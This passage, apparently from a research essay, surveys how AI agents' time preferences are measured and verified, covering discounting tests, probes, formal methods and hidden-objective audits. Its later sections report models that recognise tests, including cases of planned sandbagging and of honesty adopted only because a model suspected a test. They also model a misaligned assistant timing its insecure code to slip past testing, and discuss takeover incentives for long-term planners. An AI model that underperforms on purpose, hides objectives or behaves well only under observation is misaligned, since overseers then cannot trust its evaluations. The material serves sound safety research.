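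Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a shorter test, the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists developed for people. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Under the hyperbolic formula, each choice has a break-even value of k, the steepness of discounting. Someone offered 50 dollars today or 80 dollars in 60 days is indifferent if k is (80/50 − 1)/60, or 0.01 per day. Anyone who waits has a lower k, and anyone who takes the 50 dollars has a higher one, so the 27 answers narrow down the person's k.

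The models' discount rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for a human control group. The table shows the present value of 100 dollars due in 180 days at such rates.

| Discounting | Value today |
|---|---|
| k = 0.013, the human control group | 30 dollars |
| k = 0.005, the upper limit for the models | 53 dollars |
| k = 0.003, within the models' range | 65 dollars |
| Interest of 10 per cent a year | 95 dollars |

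The models were patient only compared with people. Someone who could save or borrow at 10 per cent a year would have good reason to value the payment at about 95 dollars, well above the models' figure. Reasoning in writing before answering also changed the rates, making a 4-billion-parameter model favour the present more and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

A model can also show a low discount rate because it ignores the dates. If it always takes the larger sum, it will appear extremely patient, like the agent in the earlier example that had learned "take the larger number". To rule this out, researchers have to check that a longer delay makes the model less likely to wait.

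Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, made that check on several open-weight models. They offered choices such as 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in 7 days, with delays of up to 180 days, and randomised the order of the options. They then fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_r·r),

where σ is the logistic function, d is the delay in days and r is the premium for waiting. A premium of 0.25 means that the later sum is a quarter larger. If a chooser dislikes delay, b_d is negative, and a longer wait requires a larger premium.

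Suppose b₀ is −1 and b_r is 5. If b_d is −0.01, the chooser accepts a 30-day wait half the time when the premium is 26 per cent, and a 180-day wait half the time when it is 56 per cent. If b_d is +0.002, those premiums are 19 and 13 per cent, so the longer wait requires a smaller premium.

Tak and colleagues found this second, backward pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, even when it reasoned before answering. Most of the other models also lacked the expected order, though the larger Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. In gambles with stated odds, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when it reasoned, so it could weigh amounts against probabilities but did not sensibly weigh them against delays. Researchers can still fit a discount rate to such answers, but the rate doesn't describe a real trade-off. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

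### Telling a model to be patient

A tutor may need to adopt a student's time horizon instead of having a fixed one. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can shift a model's time preference. They gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in 4 weeks, and asked each model for the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment. They converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. At 0.95, a delayed 20 cents is worth 19 cents now, and at 0.62 it is worth about 12.

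Each model was told to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. The largest possible difference between the two conditions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to it. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

The answer format may explain some of these failures. An earlier switch means more patience, so a patient model should give a low number. A model that took a high number to mean "more future-oriented" would change its answer in the wrong direction even if it understood the instruction. GPT-4o's answers to the same question were also widely scattered, though it had produced an orderly curve with the 1,000-dollar questions. Researchers can't assume that a preference measured with one set of questions will show up with another.

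The two models that responded to the instructions also favoured earlier payments when told to imagine living through a disaster and later ones when told to act as a finance minister. A tutor could use this flexibility to serve students with different needs. But if a model becomes patient because a prompt tells it to, another prompt could make it impatient again.

### Choosing with a deadline

People can reasonably differ in how patient they are, so most of these questions have no correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a deadline to create questions that have one. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in 6 months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in 10 years. If the money had to be useful within 1 to 5 years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time, so choosing the larger one was a mistake however patient the model was.

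Qwen3-4B made this mistake in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. A closer analysis showed that the model was choosing largely by the position of the options. If the researchers list each payment first equally often, choosing by position produces the same average rate as guessing, about one half.

| Way of choosing | Picks the 10-year payment when listed first | Picks it when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
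| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Respects the deadline | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the later sum made almost no difference. When the prompt gave no deadline, the same model's preference stayed stable after the researchers swapped the options. Its stable answers to simple questions about patience therefore did not show that it could take a date into account.

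The researchers gave the test to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude family, chose coherently in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The smaller Claude models reached that range with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. For example, a rule such as "take the earlier payment whenever there is a deadline" would pass every case with a deadline of 1 to 5 years but fail with a deadline of 20 years, when both payments arrive in time and the later one is far larger.

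The deadline test measures whether a model chooses a plan that can achieve a stated goal by a stated date. A tutor needs this skill, because a three-month course won't help a student whose exam is in two weeks. But the prompt gives both the goal and the date, so even a perfect score doesn't show how much weight the model would give to the future if nobody mentioned a date.

### Looking inside the network

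If researchers could find where a model represents its time preference, they might not have to rely only on its answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for this in a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a preference for the short or long term from the activity in one layer. The best probe, at layer 26, was 99.2 per cent accurate.

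A probe can detect information that has no effect on the answer, so the team also used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices.
2. They copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second.
3. They measured how far this moved the second choice towards the first.

The researchers combined patching with a mathematical method that estimates such effects using less compute. Together with the probes, these methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. The attention component of layer 24, which moves information between parts of the text, had one of the largest effects.

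Within these layers, the activity for different time horizons formed clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this ordering became a clear split between a short-term and a long-term choice.

Qwen3-4B's activity thus contained detailed information about time, but the model still failed the deadline test. A developer who found an equally clear representation of the spring exam inside a tutor could not conclude that the tutor was planning for it. The same layers also contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, so their activity is not specific to time preference.

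The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a layer's activity while the model runs. At the best setting, in layer 22, steering raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. A model that had chosen the long-term completion half the time would choose it about 77 per cent of the time. Steering in the opposite direction favoured the short term. Steering also changed the plans the model wrote freely, from dealing with urgent problems to setting a strategy or the reverse, depending on the direction. Stronger steering made the text worse.

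The best probe read the model's preference at layer 26, but steering worked poorly there, so developers cannot assume that the layer where a preference is read most accurately is the right place to change it. The steering evidence comes from one small model, and the team calls it suggestive. Steering a model towards the long term in general is also too crude for most uses. In the deadline test, the steered model would favour the payment that arrives too late.

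### Making an agent wait

A model that says it would wait may not wait when it has to choose again every minute. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. In each of about 20 simulated minutes, an agent writes either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns 1 point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns 2.

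The researchers varied four things:

- Agents either worked alone or saw what the other agents in their group of six had done.
- Some agents played a child, an adult or a senior, and others had no assigned age.
- Agents craved sweets, liked them, felt neutral about them or had no stated attitude.
- Questioning themselves before each decision was either compulsory or optional.

All 19,200 trajectories used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About 12.5 per cent of the agents ate at the first opportunity, 24.1 per cent ate at some point, and the rest waited to the end.

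In a second paper, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung extended the task to eight model families and 84,540 trajectories. The larger dataset appears to include the earlier Gemini runs, because the counts match, so the second paper is probably not an independent replication. Both papers estimated how each factor changed the odds that an agent would eat in a given minute if it had waited until then. An odds ratio above 1 means the factor made eating more likely.

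| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight model families |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, against seeing peers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Compulsory self-questioning, against optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Child, against adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, against adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets, against craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Seeing peers made the Gemini agents slightly more likely to eat. Of the agents that could see others, 75.4 per cent waited to the end, compared with 76.3 per cent of those working alone. Across the eight families, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The 19,200 runs gave a precise estimate for one model but did not show how other models would respond to peers.

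Compulsory self-questioning made agents less likely to wait, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Among the Gemini agents, 74.1 per cent waited when they had to question themselves, compared with 77.6 per cent when self-questioning was optional. The effect across all the models was smaller but in the same direction. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may have focused the agents' attention on the temptation. A tutor that deliberates before every reply may therefore be no better at keeping to a long-term plan.

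The assigned characters had by far the largest effects. When the researchers removed both age and attitude to sweets from the characters, almost every agent waited. An agent told to play a child who craves sweets may eat because it is playing the part well or because it is impatient, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

Discounting cannot easily explain the timing either. An agent with discount factor γ that expects 2 points in 20 steps should wait if γ is above about 0.966 (where 2γ²⁰ = 1). One step before the end, it should wait if γ is above 0.5. Waiting becomes more attractive at every step, so an agent with a fixed γ that waits at the start should keep waiting until the end. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k. Yet nearly half of the Gemini agents that ate did so after the first opportunity. Random variation in the answers or a change in how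 the agent interpreted the task could explain this.

Doubt about the promised reward would also look like impatience. If an agent believed each step carried a 3.4 per cent chance of the experiment breaking down, it would have about an even chance of getting the 2 points, so it would be indifferent between eating and waiting even if it didn't discount at all.

### What agents write before giving in

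Bogdanov and colleagues collected the last piece of reasoning from each agent that ate. They developed seven categories from 100 examples, then had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sort the rest. Two of the researchers audited 200 examples and agreed closely with Gemini's labels. The table covers 13,780 explanations.

| Reason the agent gave | Share |
|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% |
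| Permission, rules or self-control | 12.8% |
| Fatigue or boredom | 10.6% |
| What peers were doing | 2.5% |
| A mistaken belief about the rules | 1.6% |
| A special opportunity | 0.8% |

Impulse fell from 42.6 per cent of the explanations in the first few minutes to 16 per cent in the last few, while fatigue rose to 19.7 per cent and weighing costs and benefits rose to 42.4 per cent. Agents playing children mostly wrote about impulse, while those playing seniors mostly wrote about costs and benefits.

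These explanations closely resemble what people might say, but a language model doesn't get tired after 15 short messages. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, and that the task also made some reasons more plausible at certain times. They treat the categories as descriptions of what the agents wrote and make no claim about what caused the choice.

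The models also differed in when and how often they failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B tended to give in early. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second rise in failures near the end. GPT-4o-mini rarely failed, but in one published run it waited 16 minutes and ate at minute 17. A five-minute test would have missed the late failures, just as a one-week trial of a tutor could miss problems that start in the second month.

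Explanations with more reasoning were not more consistent. The researchers counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" and looked for statements in favour of both waiting and eating. Such contradictions appeared in 0.43 per cent of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words and 1.89 per cent of those with the most. The correlation was very weak, and the comparison covered only agents that ate, so it doesn't show that reasoning causes failure. But it does give developers a reason not to treat a long justification as evidence that an agent will keep to its plan.

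### Running a simulated business

Other tests give agents much longer tasks. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending-machine business for many simulated days. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is its net worth at the end.

Like METR's time horizon, this score mainly measures ability. The benchmark gives the agent its objective, and a poor result can come from forgotten deliveries, bad prices or confused records.

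A small change could let the test measure preference too. Suppose the agent in a 200-day simulation can buy a second machine for 300 dollars that earns 4 dollars a day. A machine bought on day 10 earns 760 dollars by the end, for a profit of 460 dollars, but one bought on day 150 earns only 200 dollars, for a loss of 100 dollars. An agent that buys the machine early but declines to buy it late is taking the remaining time into account.

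If the agent refuses on day 10, the researchers could ask it to predict the final balance with and without the machine. A wrong prediction would point to a lack of ability. If it correctly predicted a gain of 460 dollars and still refused, impatience would be a better explanation, although it might also be holding on to cash so that it doesn't run out. To distinguish between these two explanations, the researchers could give the agent enough money to cover any shortage and offer the same choice again.

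### Why a patient answer may mean little

Most of these tests were designed for people and offer rewards, such as a marshmallow or 100 dollars, that are of no use to a language model. When a model chooses a payment, it may be predicting what a person would say, giving the advice it considers sensible, or continuing a familiar kind of text. Its answer is therefore weak evidence of how it would trade off rewards that affect its own behaviour, though the answer can still matter because users ask models for financial advice.

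Imitation is especially hard to exclude when the test is famous. Descriptions of the marshmallow experiment are common in psychology writing and make it clear that waiting is the admirable choice. A model that recognised the experiment could wait for that reason alone. Recognising any situation as a test may also change a model's behaviour, as it seems to have done in OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiments on covert actions.

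A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the models lack the necessary ability. Qwen3-4B doesn't use dates consistently, so calling it patient or impatient would be misleading. Several leading models passed the deadline test, so lack of ability may matter less for them, but the other explanations still apply.

In all of these tests, the researchers decide which reward is larger, and patience means waiting for it. The tests do not measure whether the person concerned would endorse the later reward after reflection, and better models would not close that gap. For someone who will lose their home on Friday, 100 dollars today may be a better choice than 200 dollars in six months. An assistant that always recommended waiting would score as highly patient but serve that person badly.

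### What a better test would vary

A better test would start by asking a person for their aim after they have had time and information to think about it. Researchers would then change one feature of the situation at a time. The model's choice should respond to changes such as a different aim, a new deadline or a longer delay, but not to changes such as the order of the options, the wording or the answer labels.

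Researchers would also need to make the options equally certain and equal in the work they require. If the later reward is less certain or takes more work, a model may avoid it for reasons unrelated to time. Researchers could state each option's chance of success, make the amount of work the same, and check that the model can correctly identify when each result will arrive. Only cases in which it passed that check would count as evidence about preference.

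For the algebra tutor, four cases would already separate some simple rules.

| Student's considered aim | What the student asks for | Choice that serves the aim |
|---|---|---|
| To solve problems alone by the spring | A finished solution | Guided practice |
| To complete a biology report that needs one calculation | A finished solution | The solution |
| To solve problems alone by the spring | Guided practice | Guided practice |
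| To pass an exam tomorrow | A three-week course | A short review tonight |

A tutor that always gives students what they ask for gets the second and third cases right, and one that always takes the slower option gets the first and third right. Both score 50 per cent, but they don't fail the same two cases, so researchers should publish the results for each case as well as the average. A tutor that considers both the aim and the date can get all four right.

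The researchers could then repeat the cases over many lessons. In some runs, the student might become tired, ask for solutions more insistently or give lower ratings after difficult exercises, while their considered aim stayed the same. In other runs, the student would sincerely change their aim after reconsidering it, and the tutor should follow the new aim. Without those runs, a tutor that kept following the first instruction would look as good as one that kept track of what the student wanted.

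Some of the cases should look like ordinary use, with no familiar experiment or obvious scoring. Researchers could also tell otherwise identical agents that different behaviours would earn a high score, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the agents' choices followed the score or the student's aim. Where possible, they should follow real students until the spring to check that the choices the test counts as correct helped them. A perfect result would still fit more than one choice criterion, but far fewer than a preference for 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents today does.

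## Can anyone verify that an agent chooses by the intended long-term criterion?

To trust its AI tutor for a whole year, a school would need evidence that the tutor gives the intended weight to the student's progress by spring, even in situations nobody has tested. That evidence could come from the tutor's behaviour, a mathematical proof or an inspection of its network.

### What choices can establish

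Suppose an agent turns down a reward of 1 now and waits ten steps for a reward of 3. If it discounts exponentially, its γ must be above about 0.896, the value at which 3γ¹⁰ equals 1. A hyperbolic discounter with k below 0.2 would also wait, and so would an agent that ignores delay and follows the rule "always wait".

Further choices can separate these explanations.

| Choice | Exponential, γ = 0.93 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | "Wait up to 20 steps" | "Always wait" |
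|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now or 3 after 10 steps | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| 1 now or 3 after 30 steps | takes the 1 | takes the 1 | takes the 1 | waits |
| 1 now or 1,000 after 30 steps | waits | waits | takes the 1 | waits |
| 1 now or 20 after 100 steps | takes the 1 | waits | takes the 1 | waits |

The researcher can tell the four agents apart by these four choices, but only because she had already thought of all four agents. An agent that discounts exponentially up to 100 steps and ignores everything later would match the first column exactly. The researcher also has to know what the agent counts as a reward. A tutor that waits for a higher quiz score makes the same choices as one that waits for the student to learn, as long as the two results arrive together.

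Even unlimited observation of an agent may not be enough to verify the criterion it chooses by. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what an observer could infer about an agent's reward function from its complete behaviour, assuming the observer already knows how the agent discounts future rewards and how often it deviates from its best option.

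In an invented example, a student chooses each evening between copying a finished solution and practising, which has a further effect a week later. An observer knows that the student counts next week's result at half weight and practises on 62 per cent of evenings. Under the usual model of noisy choice, practice is therefore worth 0.5 more to the student than copying. At least two sets of rewards fit this difference, so the observer cannot tell from it which rewards the student has.

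| Explanation | Copying tonight | Practising tonight | Effect of practice next week | Advantage of practice at γ = 0.5 | Advantage of practice at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice pays off later | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Practice is fun but costly later | 1 | 4 | −5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

More evenings of data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same behaviour. But they lead to opposite recommendations for developers who want a tutor to take a longer view, with γ at 0.9 per week. The tutor encourages practice if the developers accept the first explanation and hands over the solution if they accept the second.

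Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every environment with episodes of limited length whenever the observed agent's discount for the next step differs from the one the developers want to use. For any reward function, there is then another that explains the behaviour equally well but has a different best policy. The result covers exponential, hyperbolic and other patterns of discounting.

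With non-exponential discounting, the observer must also know how the agent handles its changes of mind. In an example from the paper, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. With the same rewards and discounting, a resolute agent keeps to its plan and exercises, a naive agent joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated agent never joins because it foresees that it would go home.

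For an AI agent, researchers would also have to infer the discounting and the planning method. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any simple model of how goals lead to behaviour will be partly wrong. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. It also cites a result by Cao and colleagues that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the example, an observer could learn a lot from evenings when practice had no effect the following week. Developers can place an AI agent in many more environments than a person, so this approach is promising for agents that behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them.

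### Proofs about a known model

Formal methods can check every case in a mathematical model, not just a sample. Model checking, which computer scientists have developed since the early 1980s, uses a finite model of a system and a formula describing the desired behaviour. A program examines every state the system can reach and either confirms that the formula holds or produces a counterexample. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, calculates the probability that the formula holds.

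Take the earlier end "reach A, then never enter B", where A is solving problems alone and B is going back to copying. Suppose a tutor follows a fixed policy, and the school has this model of a student's progress from week to week:

- A learning student has a 10 per cent chance of becoming independent and a 2 per cent chance of giving up for good.
- An independent student has a 20 per cent chance of becoming confident and a 5 per cent chance of going back to copying.
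- A confident student never goes back.

Otherwise, nothing changes that week. Let y be the chance of success for an independent student and x the chance for a learning student. Then

y = 0.2 + 0.75y, so y = 0.8

x = 0.1y + 0.88x, so x = 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67.

If the model is right, two-thirds of students will achieve the goal under this policy. The calculation covers every possible sequence of weeks, which no trial could do. It does not depend on the tutor's reasons for acting, so a tutor that chooses only by quiz scores also passes if its action in each state of the model matches this policy's. The proof can therefore establish good results without establishing that the tutor chooses by the intended criterion.

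The model must also be small and correct. Forty yes-or-no facts about a student give about 1.1 trillion possible states. If the model omits a 0.1 per cent weekly chance that a confident student relapses, it puts the long-run chance of success at two-thirds when it is actually zero, because relapse is eventually certain. This error matters much less over a limited period, since 97 per cent of confident students would go 30 weeks without a relapse.

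### When a rare event decides everything

A learning agent usually starts without a correct model and has to estimate one from experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines what such an agent can guarantee for objectives in linear temporal logic, the notation used earlier for "never" and "at some point". The paper considers a guarantee that, in any environment, an algorithm will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience. It proves that this guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has achieved the objective. This rules out "eventually reach A", "never enter B" and the combination of the two.

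Their explanation uses two environments that look almost identical. In the tutor's case, the first environment has two teaching methods, and in most lessons neither has any lasting effect. With a small probability p, one method makes the student permanently independent, while the other permanently puts them off mathematics. In the second environment, the effects of the two methods are swapped.

Until the tutor has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which method is which. If it always uses the right one, the student eventually succeeds with certainty, but if it always uses the wrong one, the student eventually fails with certainty, however small p is. To pick the right method with probability 1 − δ in either environment, it needs at least

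log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

sample lessons. For a 90 per cent chance of being right, the minimum is:

| Chance of a lasting effect per lesson | Sample lessons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.6 million |

Since the tutor doesn't know p, it cannot tell when it has seen enough. The researchers also ran several published algorithms on problems of this kind, and the experience the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

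A deadline removes the difficulty. If the objective covers only the next 30 lessons and p is one in a million, the choice of method changes the chance of success by at most 0.003 percentage points, so either method is nearly optimal. Discounting has a similar effect. Both make the objective learnable by giving little or no weight to the distant event that someone with a long-term goal may care about most.

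Yang and colleagues describe other ways to weaken the demand. Developers can accept the best guarantee that the data allow, though it may be empty. They can also assume something about the environment, such as a minimum value for p. If a school knew that every lasting effect occurred at least once in 1,000 lessons on average, a guarantee would be possible, but someone would have to establish this without relying on the same limited experience.

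### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build advanced AI around formal guarantees from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the chance of a violation rather than a complete proof.

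The world model can leave things out as long as it includes all future effects that matter to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should err on the side of caution if possible. In the student model, the school could assume that a confident student's weekly chance of relapse is anywhere between 0 and 0.1 per cent, and require the guarantee to hold for the worst case. This works for a guarantee about the next 30 weeks, but not for one about the rest of the student's life, because the worst case makes relapse very likely over that time.

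Andrew Dickson made the best-known criticism in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it supports claims about the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. He thought accurate enough models of biology or human society were unlikely in the near future. Supporters can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models with safety margins, for example when they design bridges. That answer is persuasive for systems that engineers understand well, such as power grids, but weaker for a tutor, since nobody has an equation for how a teenager's attitude to mathematics will change over a year.

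The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on this approach, called Safeguarded AI, in 2024. Some of the clearest progress has been in proofs about computer programs. In a benchmark published in September 2025, researchers gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for general mathematical proofs. AI may therefore make verifiers much less work to use. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and "what the student would endorse on reflection" lacks the exact mathematical definition that a program's behaviour has.

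### Looking for plans inside a network

If an agent's criterion is stored in its network, researchers might be able to read it directly. Some of the clearest evidence that a trained network can contain a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without built-in search. They trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could recover a planned route many moves before the network carried it out. When the researchers changed the activity that represented the route, the network followed the altered route in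 most of the test levels, which shows that it used the plan to choose its moves.

Researchers at FAR AI found that a similar network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. When they gave it extra time to compute before its first move, most of the circles disappeared, so the network had probably been using those moves to finish planning. An observer who saw only the moves might have mistaken the circling for short-sightedness.

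A plan shows what the agent intends to do and how many moves ahead it has worked out, but not how much it values later results. If the only reward comes from finishing the level, the shortest solution is best for every γ between 0 and 1, so agents with γ of 0.9 and 0.99 would form the same plan. To estimate γ, researchers would need levels where the agent must choose between a small reward soon and a large one later. They would then have to find the activity that represents the weight of each reward.

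Language models are harder to inspect because they have no fixed board on which to locate a plan. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found activity in one small model that represented time horizons. They suggest monitoring such activity while a model runs and intervening if it drifts, as a possible safeguard for important decisions. But they studied a single financial task, and much of what they could decode was a date from the prompt. To use this safeguard with a tutor, a developer would have to show that the tutor represents the weight it gives to the spring even when nobody mentions the spring, and that the same representation controls its choices across subjects and students.

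### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and tested whether other researchers could find it.

1. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in the reward models used for RLHF. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contained chocolate.
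2. They trained the model to exploit most of these flaws but left five out.
3. They checked that the model also exploited the five it had never practised, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.
4. They trained it not to reveal this aim.
5. Four teams that knew nothing about the training had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into features people can often interpret.

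The experiment is good evidence that auditors can discover an objective they were not told about, and that access to more than the model's answers helps. The task was probably easier than many real audits because the objective produced odd behaviour, such as chocolate in unsuitable recipes, and the training data contained documents describing the supposed flaws. A tutor that gradually came to undervalue the spring might behave normally in every lesson, and its training data might contain no such documents.

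Later in 2025, Anthropic tried AI auditors on the same model. A single automated investigation found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Cheap audits could be useful even at these rates, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

Researchers could adapt the design to test whether auditors can identify a model's preference horizon. They could train one tutor to ignore effects after a month and another to count effects for two years, then ask teams of auditors to work out which is which without being told. If the auditors succeeded many times, on models trained in different ways, their judgment of a model whose horizon nobody knew would deserve some trust.

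### Can a capable long-term planner be tested?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) doubt that tests can verify whether the most capable agents choose by the intended long-term criterion. Their policy article in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, focuses on AI systems that plan over a long time horizon far better than people do. Such an agent, if it aims to maximise its reward, has a strong incentive to take control away from people who might withhold that reward. The researchers argue that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive.

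A tester could give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control to see whether it acts on the intended long-term criterion. But if the agent took the opportunity, the test could cause a disaster. The tester could instead create a false opportunity in a sealed environment. However, an agent that recognised the test would have good reason to behave well until it was deployed, so its good behaviour would not show whether it acts on that criterion.

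In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen added that the danger could arrive without warning. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that false opportunities expose dangerous agents, but those results would no longer be relevant once an agent could tell that the opportunities were false.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how much the value of testing depends on whether an AI can recognise tests. A company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned and wants to write insecure code. The assistant passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would have a 1 per cent chance of failing each test, it would pass them all only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the company can be almost certain that its assistant is safe. If a misaligned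 assistant can recognise tests, it passes every time, and the probability of misalignment remains 50 per cent.

Tests that the assistant cannot distinguish from real use fall between these extremes. Suppose the company will use the assistant 10,000 times if it passes, and a misaligned assistant wants to write as many insecure programs as possible. Because it must behave the same way in both settings, its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs. The tests limit the damage even if the assistant knows they exist, but ten insecure programs could still be too many for a bank.

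A system doesn't need to reason about tests to defeat them. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from reproducing quickly by checking their rate in test periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the tests and quickly otherwise. In a human-made example, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but started to reject them after an update that took effect months later.

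### Models that recognise evaluations

Language models already recognise many tests. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts as evaluations or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, while a human baseline scored 0.92. A model with that score would often misclassify individual conversations, so it could still mistake a realistic test for real use.

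Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was taking a biology test and had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. In a similar case, Apollo Research asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that discovery of the underperformance would prevent its deployment. Apollo reports that o3 sometimes graded the record honestly only because it had inferred that it was being tested. In both cases, a tester who saw only the final answer would have recorded honest behaviour.

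By early 2026, models noticing that they were being tested had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described preliminary tests by Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo judged that more of the same tests would provide little evidence either way and decided against a formal assessment.

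Researchers might get around this dilemma by trying to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, instead of making the test more convincing. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved better partly because it recognized them as tests. However, the method depends on finding all the relevant internal activity, and researchers could not easily tell whether some recognition remained.

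These findings are evidence that models can recognise tests, but they do not show that current models have long-term goals to hide. The models studied also often write down their suspicion that they are being tested. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would be harder to catch.

### The proposed ban and the replies

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of capability, and exempt systems that only imitate people. He accepted that the rule would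 also block some harmless agents, and said governments should relax it once researchers can verify that such agents are safe.

The words "designed to" make the rule easier to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a training method more easily than a network's criterion. But the definition would miss a model that acquired long-term goals by accident while training on short tasks, which Carlsmith argued could happen. It would also cover a model trained on year-long tasks that had learned only to follow the next instruction.

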